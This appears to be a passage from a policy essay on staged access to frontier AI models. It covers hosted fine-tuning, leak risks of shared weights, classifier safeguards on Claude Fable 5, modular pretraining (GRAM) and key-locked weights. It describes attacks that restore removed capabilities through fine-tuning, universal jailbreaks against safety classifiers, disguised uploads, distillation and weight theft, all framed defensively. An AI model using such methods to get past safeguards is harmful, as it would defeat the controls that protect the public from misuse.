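While the developer hosts the model, an attacker may have to pay repeatedly to restore a removed capability. Suppose an attack costs $500, including a new account, and the developer closes the account after a week on average. Keeping the capability for a year would then cost one attacker about $26,000. With public weights, the attacker pays $500 once and everyone else can use the restored copy. The developer can't take back answers the model has already given, though, and some attackers need only a few. Others collect outputs in bulk to train their own model.

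Hosted fine-tuning gives customers much more freedom than only sending requests to a model. Thinking Machines' service, Tinker, lets them use their own data, loss functions and training loops. The company accepts that this allows more misuse than requests alone, but expects less than with public weights because it can monitor customers and cut them off. It also cites a useful application of fine-tuning. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.

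How well a provider can police fine-tuning depends on how it removed the capability. If it used unlearning, training on Wikipedia articles may restore the capability, so the customer's data would look harmless and the provider would have to test every tuned model. If it filtered the pretraining data, an attacker has to upload text on the missing subject, and the provider already has a classifier for such text. The attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models used about 150 million tokens of distinct text. A classifier with 400 million parameters, roughly the size of the one O'Brien and colleagues used, could screen all of it in five minutes at the chip speed assumed earlier. That would cost about 33 cents, compared with $136 for the attack. The provider would still have to check who its customers are, because an attacker might disguise the text and an honest virologist might upload the same papers.

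Giving the weights to vetted organisations is much riskier, because a single leak amounts to publication. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

That is about 10% for 10 recipients, 39% for 50 and 87% for 200. A developer could avoid most of this risk by letting researchers inspect the weights on its own machines. Once the weights are public, people will modify them and then build further modifications on those versions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that a safety evaluation of the original model doesn't carry over to the modified copies.

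### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic used the early stages of this approach in 2026. In April it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that would use it to secure software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, they included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They used the model through Anthropic's interface or cloud services and did not receive the weights. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so staging can be expensive for the developer too. It later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

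On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its existing partners. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. When they flag one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic also planned to give selected biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

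In a set of hacking tests where nobody tried to evade the classifiers, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress. An external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past the safeguards, in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. It keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days to help with this, which some business customers may dislike.

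The classifiers also affect many honest users. Anthropic says they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. Suppose the figure is 5%, one session in 10,000 is malicious, and the classifiers catch every malicious session. Then 499 of every 500 flagged sessions are innocent. Users in those sessions still get an answer, though a weaker one. Anthropic can also narrow the classifiers later without retraining the model.

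None of this removes a capability. Fable 5's weights contain all of Mythos 5's capabilities, so publishing them would immediately give everyone the restricted version. But hosting lets the developer withdraw access. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) reports that within days of the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access on national security grounds, and both models went offline for every customer. Anthropic later restored them.

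### A stripped model for most users and a fuller one for some

A developer can get more lasting protection by giving most users a model that never learned the dangerous subject, and vetted users a fuller one. With ordinary data filtering, this requires a separate training run for each version. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, get several versions from one run by extending gradient routing, the method that stores a subject in reserved weights. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each restricted subject to every layer of the network. The output of each layer's feed-forward part is then:

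h_out = Σ mᵢ × Eᵢ(h_in)

E₁ is the main block, which is always on, and the other E's are the modules. The switch mᵢ is 1 if the user is allowed to access subject i and 0 otherwise.

Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. It performed about as well as five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the training compute. In principle, the four modules allow 16 combinations. GRAM also withheld more restricted knowledge than data filtering did when labels were missing. With half the training data unlabeled, the model without its modules predicted text on the restricted subjects as well as an ordinary model would after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for data filtering. But the team's fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens, and nobody has tested whether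 the restricted knowledge stays in the modules after the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper arrangement for closed models. Everyone uses the same filtered model, but when a trusted user asks a question, the provider lets the model consult a database of sensitive material. The provider doesn't need to train a second model, and it can remove a document or revoke a user's access at any time. The arrangement works only as well as retrieval does, so it suits looking up a fact better than following a long, unfamiliar procedure.

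These designs work on the developer's servers because the developer controls the switches, the database and the list of trusted users. A developer that publishes the model can first delete the modules and keep the database private, but it can no longer stop people from fine-tuning the model or supplying their own documents. If a module leaked, anyone with the file could restore that subject without any training. In the 800-million-parameter model, each subject's module has about 49 million parameters, which fit in a file of roughly 100 megabytes.

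In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) try to let developers keep control of a model after publishing it. Rearranging about 5% of the weights according to a secret key gives an otherwise ordinary model extra abilities. A 180-million-parameter model recalled all 400 invented biographies with the key and none without it. Fine-tuning on half of the biographies revealed nothing about the other half, and 90% of the key was almost useless. The scheme can add as little as 5% to pretraining compute.

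El Feghali and colleagues tested only two small models and did not prove that the lock is secure. Even if nobody could break the lock, a trusted user could leak the key, which would take up less than 300 kilobytes for a 100-billion-parameter model, and the developer could not revoke it. The lock also doesn't stop anyone from teaching the model the subject again. In the biography test, the locked model learned whatever the attacker trained it on about as fast as an ordinary model did.

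### Who gets access, and for how long?

Vetting tends to favour incumbents. Most of the launch partners in Project Glasswing are large technology companies, and some of them sell security products. The usual reply is that their work also helps others. Fortune (2026) reported that the organisations maintaining critical software could also scan open-source code, which anyone can use. Anthropic also promised $4 million in donations to open-source security groups and a programme that security organisations can apply to. This widens access, but Anthropic still decides who gets it. A developer could answer the objection better by publishing its admission criteria and letting an outside body hear appeals.

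Another worry is that a temporary restriction will become permanent. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's launch to that of GPT-2, which OpenAI promoted in 2019 while withholding it. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 about nine months later, and Anthropic took only nine weeks to offer a public version of its Mythos-class model, Fable 5. But Fable 5 is hosted, which doesn't satisfy people who want weights. Thinking Machines says explicitly that its stages need not end in publication.

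In June, after the US order took Anthropic's models offline, Z.ai objected that frontier AI should not be a privilege that a few can revoke at any moment. Two months later, it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters he knew of no Chinese developer that had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access first and published the weights after two weeks of evaluation. A short period of staged access can therefore end in open weights, but the period can also be too short. Z.ai had listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, and two weeks is very little time for maintainers to fix that many unless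 they already knew about them.

Staging also fails if someone steals the weights, because the thief bypasses every stage. Developers can limit the damage by also removing what they can from the hosted model. A thief would then have to restore the missing subject, and one who wanted the sensitive database would have to steal it separately. This doesn't help with Fable 5, where the safeguards are separate from the weights.

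A delay loses much of its value if a competitor publishes an equally capable model. Open models trail closed ones by only a few months, so the early stages of access have to produce results within that time. Thinking Machines accepts that the stages must move quickly enough for defenders' lessons to stay relevant. The head start can still be worthwhile if defenders use it to fix flaws, as Project Glasswing's partners did. A rival model's release also weakens the case for withholding the weights, so a developer that keeps reviewing its decision can end the delay once it stops being useful.

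### What evidence should move a model to the next stage?

The evidence that justifies one stage of access may be irrelevant to the next. Anthropic had said it would offer Mythos-level capabilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse, and its jailbreak tests are directly relevant to whether they can. Those tests would not help decide whether to publish the weights, because anyone running the model privately could leave out the classifiers.

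Before offering hosted fine-tuning, a provider needs to know how dangerous customers could make the model and how often it would detect them doing so. Before sharing weights with vetted organisations, it needs evidence about their security. Before publishing the weights, it needs worst-case tests that include retrieval, fine-tuning on the removed material, and distillation from the best current teacher models. It also needs to know whether defenders have finished the work that the delay was meant to give them time to do.

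Records of monitored use can help, and Thinking Machines wants to use them to anticipate what people will do once controls are removed. But a period without recorded misuse is weak evidence of safety, because people planning serious harm have good reason to wait for the weights to be released rather than use a service that records their requests.

Tse and colleagues propose sorting models into three zones. A developer may publish the weights of a model in the green zone, where the risk is broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. In the yellow zone it should restrict or stage access, and in the red zone it should suspend the release. They argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a hosted one, and that developers should repeat the affected tests when they change how they release a model. They acknowledge that nobody has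 yet set risk thresholds specifically for open weights. They cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staging, but don't say what test result would have stopped its release.

No developer appears to have published a rule precise enough for outsiders to predict when a model will move to the next stage. The three tiers in DeepSeek's December policy set conditions for publishing weights but not for moving between stages, and they rely on expert judgement instead of fixed limits. A usable rule would specify the attacks a model must withstand, the results that would block publication, and a date by which the developer must decide or explain a further delay. Thinking Machines says it has not yet decided what evidence should justify each step, how to allow for uncertainty, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. It plans to publish a more detailed framework that includes conditions for stopping.
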